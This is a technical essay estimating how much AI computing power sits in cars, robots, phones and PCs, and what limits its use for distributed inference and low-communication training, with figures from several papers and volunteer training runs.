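EVXL notes that the average car is parked 95 percent of the time, or 22.8 hours a day. At Musk's figure of one kilowatt, a car that computed whenever it was parked would use 22.8 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly a third of a typical 75-kilowatt-hour battery. A full battery would last a little over three days unplugged. The computer would use about 8,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $1,400 at 17 cents each. Today's AI4 computers, at 100 watts, would use a tenth of that. Stumpf's figures give AI4 about 2.5 TOPS per watt, slightly less than the H100's 2.8, so the cars would need a little more electricity for the same work, and it would be bought at household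 prices.

EVXL calls battery wear perhaps the most significant obstacle, because computing would continuously drain and recharge the battery, but the amount of wear depends on where the power comes from. A one-kilowatt computer running from the battery alone would use the equivalent of 111 full charges a year, compared with about 40 for driving 12,000 miles. A car that computed only while plugged in could draw most of its power from the wall. A 100-watt computer would add only 11 charges a year even if the car were unplugged. Battery wear is therefore a strong objection to the fleet Musk imagined, but a fairly weak one to using today's cars, as long as they are plugged in.

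Constant use would also wear out the computer. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk suggested a novel use for 'bored' Tesla cars* raises the possibility that the chips would have a shorter life, and Tom's Hardware mentions longer exposure to heat. A computer that works only while the car is driving runs for about 1.2 hours a day, so running it constantly would multiply its hours by twenty. Wear matters more in a car than in a laptop because the same computer helps with steering and braking, and its failure could keep the car off the road.

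Connections are slow by datacenter standards. Stumpf notes that a Model 3's Wi-Fi has a theoretical maximum of 1,300 megabits per second, and real speeds are well below that, while machines in Amazon's cloud have 10,000. Uploads over Starlink satellite internet reach only 5 to 20 megabits per second. EVXL argues that home connections can't handle continuous transfers measured in terabytes. That would rule out work in which cars constantly exchange data with each other, but Elluswamy's batches of documents require sending very little data. A 300-kilobyte text file takes about an eighth of a second to send at 20 megabits per second. Stumpf also notes that Tesla built these chips for 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, so they may not suit models that need other number formats.

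Consent is harder to solve with engineering. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer expect owners to object to others using their electricity and hardware unless they get something in return. EVXL also raises privacy concerns, citing reports that Tesla engineers had shared footage from owners' cars. Customers who sent documents to the fleet would also have a privacy problem, because cars in strangers' garages would process their files. Payment could win over many owners, but they would profit only if it exceeded the cost of electricity and wear, and Musk has never named an amount.

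Tesla could avoid the question by using cars it owns. In September 2026 it started using the Cybercab, a car built for its robotaxi service, in Austin. Its factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. If the cars carry AI4 computers, 125,000 of them would hold only 15,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents. Robotaxis also earn money by driving, so they should spend less time parked than private cars.

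### Nio, XPeng and Li Auto

Some Chinese carmakers install faster computers than Tesla does. Nio's cars from 2022 onwards had four Nvidia Orin chips with a combined speed of 1,016 TOPS. XPeng has since put up to three of its own Turing chips in the most expensive versions of its cars, totaling about 2,250 TOPS, roughly what TrendForce reports for Tesla's AI5. Li Auto has used one or two Orin chips and, more recently, Nvidia's faster Thor.

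These three companies have sold more than 3 million cars, but many are older or cheaper models with much slower computers. As with phones, round numbers can give a low and a high estimate. If 1.5 million of their cars average 250 TOPS, they hold 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 4 million average 750 TOPS, they hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Tesla's fleet. TOPS figures also overstate how well the Nvidia chips would run language models, which depends on memory bandwidth too. Electrek gives Orin a bandwidth of about 205 gigabytes per second and Thor about 273, both below AI4's 384.

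Nio planned a second use for its cars' computers before Musk did. When it introduced the four-chip design in 2021, it reserved one chip for training on the car itself. Nio presented this as a way to improve its driving software and adapt it to each driver, not as computing for sale.

Tesla's cars and the Chinese cars together have between 1.2 and 3.2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, only 4 to 7 percent of the estimate for the world's phones, computers and consoles. But an AI4 car is much more useful than a phone. It is as fast as 8 to 17 phones at 30 TOPS each, and it has liquid cooling, a large battery and often a charger at home.

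### Robots now and in Tesla's plans

Robots hold far less AI capacity than vehicles. For each of three kinds of robot, the table shows a year's shipments multiplied by the speed of the robot's computer. Both figures are round-number assumptions, with ranges wide enough to cover large errors. The high case for humanoid robots assumes that each has a computer in the class of Nvidia's Thor.

| Robots shipped in a year | Low case | H100-equivalents | High case | H100-equivalents |
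|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 15,000 × 150 TOPS | 1,100 | 60,000 × 1,000 TOPS | 30,300 |
| Warehouse | 150,000 × 5 TOPS | 400 | 300,000 × 40 TOPS | 6,100 |
| Household, mostly vacuum cleaners | 20 million × 1 TOPS | 10,100 | 30 million × 6 TOPS | 91,000 |
| Total | | 11,600 | | 127,400 |

Even the high total is less than an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Most of the total is in vacuum cleaners, whose computers have too little memory to run a language model of any size. The humanoid robots could run one, but there are so few of them that together they have the capacity of a small datacenter.

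Tesla's production plans would change this, if the company carries them out. In its first-quarter update, Tesla described a production line in Fremont, California, designed for 1 million Optimus humanoid robots a year, and a later one in Texas designed for 10 million. With an AI5 computer in each robot, a year's output would hold:

1 million robots × 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents

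10 million robots × 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 10 to 13 million H100-equivalents

A year's output of robots from the Fremont line at full capacity would therefore have roughly as much computing capacity as all the Teslas on the road today. The Texas line would add a fifth to a quarter of the world's current datacenter capacity every year. If a robot carries a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, an AI5 computer drawing 800 watts would drain it in two and a half hours, even if the robot never moved. Robots therefore couldn't run at these speeds for long on battery power, and would have to do any outside computing work while docked at a charger.

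Those volumes are still a long way off. In July 2026 Tesla was installing the Fremont line and planned to use the first robots to collect training data. Musk warned on the July call that production would grow slowly at first, because every part is new and no supply chain exists. He also said Tesla would not have enough AI chips to expand Optimus production without Terafab, the chip factory it is planning with SpaceX.

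## Running AI models on scattered devices

Nominal capacity is how much arithmetic a device's chips can do. A chip running a language model often does far less, because it has to repeatedly fetch the model from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic.

### How a model produces text

A language model first reads the prompt. All of the prompt is already there, so the chip can process its tokens together. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to finish one token before it can start the next, and for every token the chip reads all the parameters in use from memory again. This sets a ceiling on speed:

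tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers often shrink models for small devices by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, which is called quantisation. The model then takes up 4 gigabytes, or slightly more in practice. An iPhone 16 Pro reads its memory at 60 gigabytes per second:

60 GB/s ÷ 4 GB per token = 15 tokens per second

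| Device | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with HW3 | about 48 GB/s | 12 tokens per second |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 15 |
| Early Copilot+ laptop | about 135 GB/s | 34 |
| Tesla with AI4 | 384 GB/s | 96 |
| Mac with an M4 Max chip | 546 GB/s | 137 |
| Nvidia H200 datacenter chip | 4,800 GB/s | 1,200 |

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the bandwidths of the iPhone, the Mac and the H200. The results for cars are calculated upper limits, and real speeds would be lower. Even 15 tokens per second is about 11 words per second, faster than most people read, so the limit matters less to someone chatting with their own phone than to anyone using many phones for a large job.

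Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the iPhone would have to read 1.8 gigabytes per token, which would allow 33 tokens per second. But all 20 billion parameters have to be in memory, where they take up at least 10 gigabytes, and the iPhone has 8.

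*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured real speeds with a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each of four devices wrote the same long essay 20 times in a row. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens per second, half its theoretical ceiling of 80, and fell to 24 as it heated up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10. A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics chip, running on battery, reached 132. A Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, reached 6.9 with an add-on AI chip called the Hailo-10H.

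The Hailo chip has a rated speed of 40 TOPS, the same as Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ laptop. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token of this model takes about 3 billion:

6.9 tokens per second × 3 billion operations = 0.021 TOPS

The chip therefore used about 0.05 percent of its rated speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory bandwidth. The manufacturer reports almost the same speed for the same model, 6.8 tokens per second. On both phones, the software ran the model on the graphics cores and did not use the neural processor, whose TOPS rating phone makers advertise.

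TOPS are a better guide to how fast a device reads than to how fast it writes. The iPhone read its prompts at an average of 607 tokens per second, 23 times as fast as it wrote. Devices are therefore better suited to sorting or labelling long documents than to writing them. Software can still make reading slow. The Galaxy took 91 seconds to read a prompt of about 270 tokens, largely because of settings the researchers chose to keep it cool.

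### Why datacenters get more from each chip

The iPhone's memory bandwidth isn't especially low for its computing speed. The phone has 1.7 gigabytes per second for each of its 35 TOPS, compared with 2.4 for an H200, which has the same 1,979 TOPS as an H100. An H200 answering one person's question would also leave nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused.

Datacenters avoid this by batching, which means working on many answers at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the next token of every answer in the batch. If the model stores each parameter in one byte, an H200 can read 4.8 trillion parameters per second:

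4.8 trillion parameters × 2 operations = 9.6 TOPS for one answer at a time

1,979 TOPS ÷ 9.6 TOPS ≈ 206 answers at a time to reach full speed

In practice the gain is smaller, though still very large, because the model keeps a working memory of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and the chip has to read each one separately. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia B200 and raised the batch from one question to 64. The chip's power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, while the energy per question fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Those figures imply that the chip answered about 41 times as many questions per second.

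A phone or laptop serving only its owner rarely has more than one request to process at a time, so it cannot use most of the arithmetic capacity that a datacenter could. TOPS count that capacity and therefore overstate what a fleet of devices can do.

A fleet operator could recover some of this by sending each device several documents to process together. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) reports tests of such batches on a OnePlus 12 phone. Memory is the main obstacle. With a budget of only 4,096 tokens of text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took up about 1.3 gibibytes on that phone and a 3-billion-parameter model took up 2.4. Devices in use have little memory to spare. Among the home devices listed for the *Prima.cpp* (2025) experiments, a Huawei phone had 1.9 gibibytes free and an older Mac had 2.4.

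### From nominal to usable capacity

A simple formula combines the deductions other than memory:

usable capacity = nominal capacity × share enrolled × share of time idle and connected × share of peak speed sustained under heat and battery limits

The AI-capable computers in American homes and offices hold about 5.25 million H100-equivalents on paper, by the estimate of Dunnmon and colleagues. Suppose that 10 percent of them join a pool, that they are idle and connected half the time, and that they sustain 30 percent of their peak speed:

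5.25 million × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 79,000 H100-equivalents

That is 1.5 percent of the nominal figure and about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The table changes each of the three factors separately, then all three together.

| Factor | Low value | H100-equivalents | High value | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1% | 7,900 | 50% | 394,000 |
| Idle and connected | 25% | 39,000 | 90% | 142,000 |
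| Sustained | 10% | 26,000 | 60% | 158,000 |
| All three | as above | 1,300 | as above | 1,418,000 |

The share of devices enrolled makes the most difference because it depends so heavily on who pools them. If a manufacturer enrolled every device through an update, the total in the example would rise from 79,000 to 788,000 H100-equivalents.

Experiments give some idea of how much of their peak speed phones can sustain. After heating up, the iPhone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test generated text at 58 percent of its peak speed, and the Galaxy at 85 percent. Plugging in a phone does not prevent the slowdown. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that a plugged-in phone began training at 166 tokens per second, slowed to between 83 and 89, and did not recover during the run. Pausing for three seconds after each step cooled the phone, but it completed about 21 percent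 fewer steps per hour than it did without pauses.

Laptops have fans to cool them, but they run more slowly on battery power. When unplugged, the RTX 4050 laptop limited its graphics chip to about 34 watts, less than half the 75 watts it can draw, and its battery would still have lasted only two to three hours. The 30 percent in the example is lower than these tests suggest for heat alone, which allows for battery limits and inefficient software.

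The 79,000 figure does not allow enough for the memory limit. A device that writes one answer at a time uses well under 1 percent of its rated TOPS, so the figure is realistic only for jobs that devices can batch or that consist mostly of reading input.

Datacenters also run below their peak. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 percent of peak for H100s in training, while Dunnmon and colleagues counted both datacenters and personal computers at full speed. If both sustain 30 percent, the 14 million datacenter chips in the Stanford comparison provide 4.2 million H100-equivalents, and the pooled computers would add 1.9 percent to that, compared with the Stanford figure of 37.5 percent. The difference comes entirely from enrolment and idle time, since the 30 percent applies equally to both sides.

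### Separate jobs and split models

Each device in a pool can run a complete model and work on its own jobs. This suits a fleet well because the network carries only the question and the answer, a device that drops out loses only its own jobs, and twice as many devices can do twice as much work. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy suggested giving parked cars batches of documents to process, which would work this way. But each device needs enough memory for the whole model.

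Several devices can also share a model that is too large for any one of them. The usual method is pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, among the devices. One device runs the first few layers and sends its intermediate results to the next, until the last device produces a token. During training, developers can keep every device busy by sending many pieces of text through them at once. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains that when a model generates text, by contrast, each token has to pass through every device before work on the next one can begin.

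Each hop therefore adds delay. If a model runs on ten devices and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the network alone takes half a second per token. A single answer can't appear faster than two tokens per second, however fast the chips are. The devices can work on other answers in the meantime, so the group's total output falls less than the speed of any one answer.

Another method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer across the devices, which must then combine their results repeatedly for every token. This works inside a datacenter, where links are very fast. *Prima.cpp* reports a delay of about 150 milliseconds for each exchange over home Wi-Fi. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 160 exchanges per token, so the delays add up to about 24 seconds per token.

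### Measured speeds of split models

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) built Petals, a system that lets volunteers run a large model together, and describe it in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*. They tested it with BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on 14 personal and university servers across Europe and North America. Petals generated 0.83 tokens per second, compared with 2.46 for three datacenter chips in a single machine. Someone with only one graphics card would have had to keep reloading the model from ordinary memory, which would have limited the speed to at most 0.18 tokens per second.

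Network delay slowed Petals much more than low bandwidth did, because the data sent for each token is only a few kilobytes. When ten people shared ten gaming cards, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second lowered each person's speed from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens per second. Then raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 lowered it further, to 0.34.

Home devices also disconnect without warning, and the part of the working memory they held is lost. Petals keeps a copy of the data on the user's machine so that a replacement device can rebuild the lost part. In a test with a smaller model where one transfer in a hundred failed, Petals generated a 1,024-token text at 2.2 tokens per second, compared with 10.7 when nothing failed. A system that restarted after each failure did not finish within an hour.

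Newer systems are faster, though their tests used better hardware and smaller models. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first ran Petals with a 30-billion-parameter model on three high-end gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took 57 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the cards were in one datacenter. Their own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and sends one part of a batch while the chips work on another. On three cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, it generated 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals. BloomBee was producing 32 answers at once, so each advanced at about 3.4 tokens per second. The connections carried at least 280 megabits per second, more than many homes can upload. At a simulated 20 megabits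 per second, BloomBee's total fell to 67 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up output, reduced it on slower connections. In this technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all together. This raised BloomBee's output by 12.5 percent over a datacenter network. At 250 megabits per second, it lowered output from 95 to 75 tokens per second because sending all the guesses took more time than the technique saved.

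*Parallax* (2025) reports a test of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming cards. Its system completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. The cards were in separate datacenters with only about 10 milliseconds of network delay between them, so the test is weak evidence of how machines in people's homes would perform.

The *Prima.cpp* experiments ran a 70-billion-parameter model across a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone on one home Wi-Fi network, at 674 milliseconds per token, or 1.5 tokens per second. The desktop alone needed more than ten seconds per token because the model overflowed its memory. Splitting a model is worth the delay only when no single device can hold it, so for models of up to 14 billion parameters, the software that assigns the work used only the desktop, which generated at least 50 tokens per second.

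### What small models can answer

A fleet's usefulness for separate jobs therefore depends on what small models can do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 "local" models, meaning those that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million questions. Half of the questions were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. They found that these models could answer 88.7 percent of the questions correctly.

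That figure is for all the models together. It counts a question as answered if the best local model for that question got it right, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be. For the chat messages, "correct" means that another AI model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. Single models did considerably worse:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Minimum memory at 4 bits |
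|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 2 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 7 GB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 10 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 60 GB |
| Best local model for each question | 88.7% | |

The strongest single model needs far more memory than most laptops have. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B got 38 percent right on a subset of the questions and took 37 seconds for each, while a Mac with an M4 Max chip took 3.5 seconds. Local models together handled more than 93 percent of questions in creative fields but only about 60 percent in architecture and engineering.

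The Stanford calculation of a two- to fourfold gain in national AI output applied the 88.7 percent figure to a single small model with 3.6 billion active parameters. GPT-OSS-20B has that many active parameters, so its figure of 67 percent would be a better assumption. The calculated gain would then be smaller, because more questions would have to go to the large model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that, running the same models, a B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, and another datacenter chip, SambaNova's SN40L, delivered up to 1.8 times as much. Accuracy per watt favors slow devices because it ignores how long an answer takes. By this measure the iPhone was about seven times as efficient as the Mac, although it took ten times as long. Accuracy per joule accounts for time, and by that measure the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the Mac.

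The B200 had a 1.4-fold advantage in that comparison even though it handled only one question at a time. With 64 at once, its accuracy per joule on Qwen3-8B was about 28 times the Mac's. The 1.4-fold figure is therefore a minimum, and a busy datacenter has a much larger advantage. Running models on personal devices could still relieve a shortage of datacenter chips or grid connections, but it would use more electricity to get the same answers from the same model.

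### Long tasks

Each question in the main test was a single message of at most 32,000 characters, to which the model wrote one reply. AI agents work through many steps, reading files, running programs, checking the results and trying again. They produce far more text and have to keep much more of it in working memory. The consulting firm Deloitte cites an estimate that long reasoning takes more than 100 times as much computation as a simple request such as summarising an email. It predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would take place in datacenters or on companies' own servers, because the AI chips in phones and PCs were powerful enough only for simple requests.

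That prediction is too pessimistic about the best personal computers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of 245 agent tasks on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a server with eight H100s. On tasks that required operating a computer by typing commands, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5 percent of the time on the Mac and 39.7 percent on the server. On general assistant tasks, the rates were 14.2 percent on the Mac and 16.4 percent on the server. These differences are within the margin of error, so compressing the model to fit the Mac caused little or no loss of quality. But the Mac took about eleven times as long, and few people own a computer with that much memory.

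MiniMax-M2.5 dates from early 2026, so these scores probably understate what open models can do on the same Mac by the end of the year. The best local model's success rate on single questions rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025. Better models still have to fit in the device's memory, though. Kimi-K2.5, another open model in the agent tests, ran only on the server.

Devices with less memory can run either a small model or a slow one. An agent task that requires writing 100,000 tokens would take about 70 minutes at the iPhone's sustained speed, using a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model on four home devices would need almost 19 hours, and all four would have to stay connected until it finished. A fleet could run many such tasks at once, but adding devices would not make any single task finish sooner.

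## Training a large model across scattered devices

Devices that train one model together have to keep exchanging data, because training is a long series of small corrections, each building on the last. The usual method is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The machines then average these changes and apply the average to every copy before the next step. Without the averaging, each machine would produce a different model, trained only on its own share of the text.

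Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumed a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update contains one 32-bit number per parameter, and every machine has to both send and receive it:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8.3 days per update

Training on DeepSeek v3's text in batches of 63 million tokens requires about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes on the same connection, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

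### Fewer and smaller exchanges

Low-communication training changes the procedure so that machines exchange updates rarely and in compressed form. Most versions build on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All machines start from the same shared parameters, and each trains its own copy for a number of steps without contacting the others. Each machine then calculates how far its copy has moved from the shared starting point. The machines average these movements, and the average determines how the shared model changes:

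average movement = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all M machines of (new parameters − shared parameters)

DiLoCo also carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging. Every machine then starts again from the new shared model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training, but the DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality when machines take up to 500 steps on their own before each exchange.

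Compression makes each exchange smaller. Machines can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and leave out the rest. To limit the damage, each machine usually stores what it left out and adds it to its next update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe one of the most heavily compressed versions. It divides the model into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position:

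(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, this reduces an update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. But every participant has to download the updates of all the others. With 1,000 participants, each would download 2 terabytes per round unless a server averaged the updates first.

Applied one after another to Epoch AI's example, these methods make an enormous difference:

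| Method | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits per number | 5,300 years |
| Exchange after every 500 steps | 10.7 years |
| Also send 4 bits per number | 1.3 years |
| Also send only a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

The last row excludes the bits needed to record which numbers were sent. Few experiments have combined all of these methods on a large model, so the total loss of quality is uncertain.

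Machines can also keep training while they send updates. INTELLECT-1, an early training run over the internet, instead alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of exchanging updates, so its chips were idle about 16 percent of the time. A later version of DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while training continues, but each machine receives slightly outdated averages.

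*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also lets machines train without waiting for each other. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to machines that have processed more text. With eight groups of datacenter chips, the method matched the quality of ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, extra chips joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle, much as home devices might. With the most extra chips, training took 62 percent of the usual time without losing quality. But these chips were far more reliable than home devices and used a datacenter network.

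Even when machines rarely exchange updates, training very large models requires faster connections than most homes have. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the training of a 671-billion-parameter model. To keep the machines computing at least half the time, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second between sites. Exchanging updates every 300 steps reduced this to 1.7 gigabits per second, still 28 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

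### The cost of adding machines

Low-communication training becomes less efficient as more machines hold separate copies. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training computation. It then extends this to 10,000 nodes, where a node is one participating machine or group of machines. Ten thousand is about 8 multiplied by itself 4.4 times, so the loss would be:

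1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 nodes would thus need about six times as much computation as a datacenter to produce an equally good model. By the same rule, a million devices would need about 15 times as much.

The sixfold figure is a rough guess because the experiments behind it used at most eight copies. In those experiments, the loss also appeared smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues found that using eight copies raised a model's prediction error by 3.9 percent at 35 million parameters but by only 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion. Judging by their results for ordinary training, removing that 1.1 percent would take about 25 percent more computation. If every eightfold increase in nodes required 25 percent more computation instead of 50 percent, the loss at 10,000 nodes would be a factor of about 2.7.

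Other evidence points the opposite way. *SPICE* (2026) tested a method in which each machine exchanges updates with only some of the others. Its small model, with 134 million parameters, got worse as the number of copies grew. Exchanging with proportionally more machines limited the damage, but it also increases the traffic each machine has to handle. Very large fleets would also leave each device with little work. If a million devices shared a batch of 63 million tokens, each would get only 63 tokens per step. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, but nobody has shown that it tolerates batches large enough to keep a million devices busy.

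### The memory barrier

Every machine in the methods described so far has to hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than inference. In ordinary training, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its proposed change, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each change. For a model with one billion parameters:

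1 billion × 16 bytes = 16 gigabytes

Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, plus working memory for the text being processed. The same model takes up only half a gigabyte when it answers questions at 4 bits per parameter. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes, which it also needs for everything else it is running. During training, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes could hold at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the 671-billion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would need 10.7 terabytes on every machine.

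Training usually uses 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers, which phones' neural processors and Tesla's car computers are poorly suited to handling. TOPS figures are therefore an even worse guide to training performance than to inference performance.

Several techniques reduce the memory each device needs. A machine can move data it is not using from the graphics card to ordinary memory, though this slows training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, note that this reduces both memory use and communication. But developers use LoRA mainly for fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model, so someone must first train that model in the ordinary way.

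Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divide a model into blocks and give each its own training task, so that no machine has to hold more than one block. Their small test model came within about 3 percent of the prediction error of ordinary training. They report needing 0.2 gibibytes of optimizer memory per machine, compared with 100.5 for the full model. But the test model had only three blocks, so its total optimizer memory would have been about 0.6 gibibytes, and the saving in the experiment was roughly threefold. The 500-fold saving must refer to a much larger model. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived in time.

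### Splitting layers across machines

The most widely tested solution is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers. Petals uses this method for inference. In training, the machines communicate constantly because they have to pass intermediate results forward through the layers and corrections backward.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops this approach, calculated the traffic for a model with 8.6 billion parameters (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). One 4,096-token text produces 671 megabits of intermediate results at each boundary between groups of layers, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The company therefore designed the model so that these results always fit into about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. A machine can then send one hundredth of the data, and the receiving machine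 can reconstruct the rest exactly.

When a model is split across machines, widening its layers reduces the share of time each machine spends communicating. Doubling the width doubles the data crossing each boundary but quadruples the computing each machine has to do. When every machine holds a full copy instead, a larger model is harder to train because each machine needs more memory and has a larger update to communicate.

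The main drawback is that the machines depend on each other. If one group of layers falls behind, all the others have to wait. Pluralis had several machines work on each group so that any one of them could leave, and kept those machines' parameters in agreement by averaging a random 5 percent of the parameters every 20 steps, in the background. In smaller tests, training tolerated machines whose speeds differed by a factor of ten, but got worse when less than about 85 percent of this averaging succeeded.

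### What people have trained over the internet

Volunteers have trained models on consumer hardware since at least 2021. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a 2021 run in which volunteers did in 22 days what would have taken eight V100 datacenter chips more than three months. Later runs have been much larger, but most used server chips.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
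|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100 server chips |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Each participant held the full model, which rules out ordinary consumer devices |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 160 B200 server chips at a time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100 server chips |
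| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Mostly consumer and workstation cards, many of them Pluralis's own |

The FLOP figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 combined 100 independent steps with 8-bit updates. Nous Research developed Consilience and later ended the run. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company described its next goal as moving "from provability to performance". Consilience's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, helps explain why. Lidin and colleagues measured it at 24.2 percent, about what someone would get by guessing among four answers. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent.

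Covenant-72B was the first of these large models to come close to datacenter models of similar size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, the run began on September 12, 2025, and its organisers announced the finished model in March 2026. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), it was about as good as a standard model from 2023 or 2024. Anyone could join, and a program checked whether each participant's update improved the model. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges of updates. Own Your Mind, citing the Covenant paper, reports about 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

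Few people could have helped train Covenant-72B, although participation was open. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model required 1.16 terabytes of memory, close to the total on those eight chips.

Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was a two-day test that used about 1/700 of the computation. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, split the model's layers into 16 groups and ran them on single A100s in five American datacenters. The chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached in one place. At 9,000 tokens per second, the network would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. Cruz leaves consumer hardware for a later stage of the project.

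### The two Pluralis runs

Pluralis's runs are the best evidence for what consumer hardware can do. In 2025, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes software for unreliable machines with mixed hardware and slow connections. The model's layers were split across machines, so people with consumer graphics cards could take part without holding the whole model. But the machines had to exchange updates after every step, which Avraham and colleagues identified as the main bottleneck.

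They removed that requirement for Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days in May and June 2026. In total, 330 contributor machines took part. Of these, 55 percent had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22 percent had the L40S, a datacenter card, and the rest had workstation cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the network still processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of rated computing speed, it was 63 percent as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

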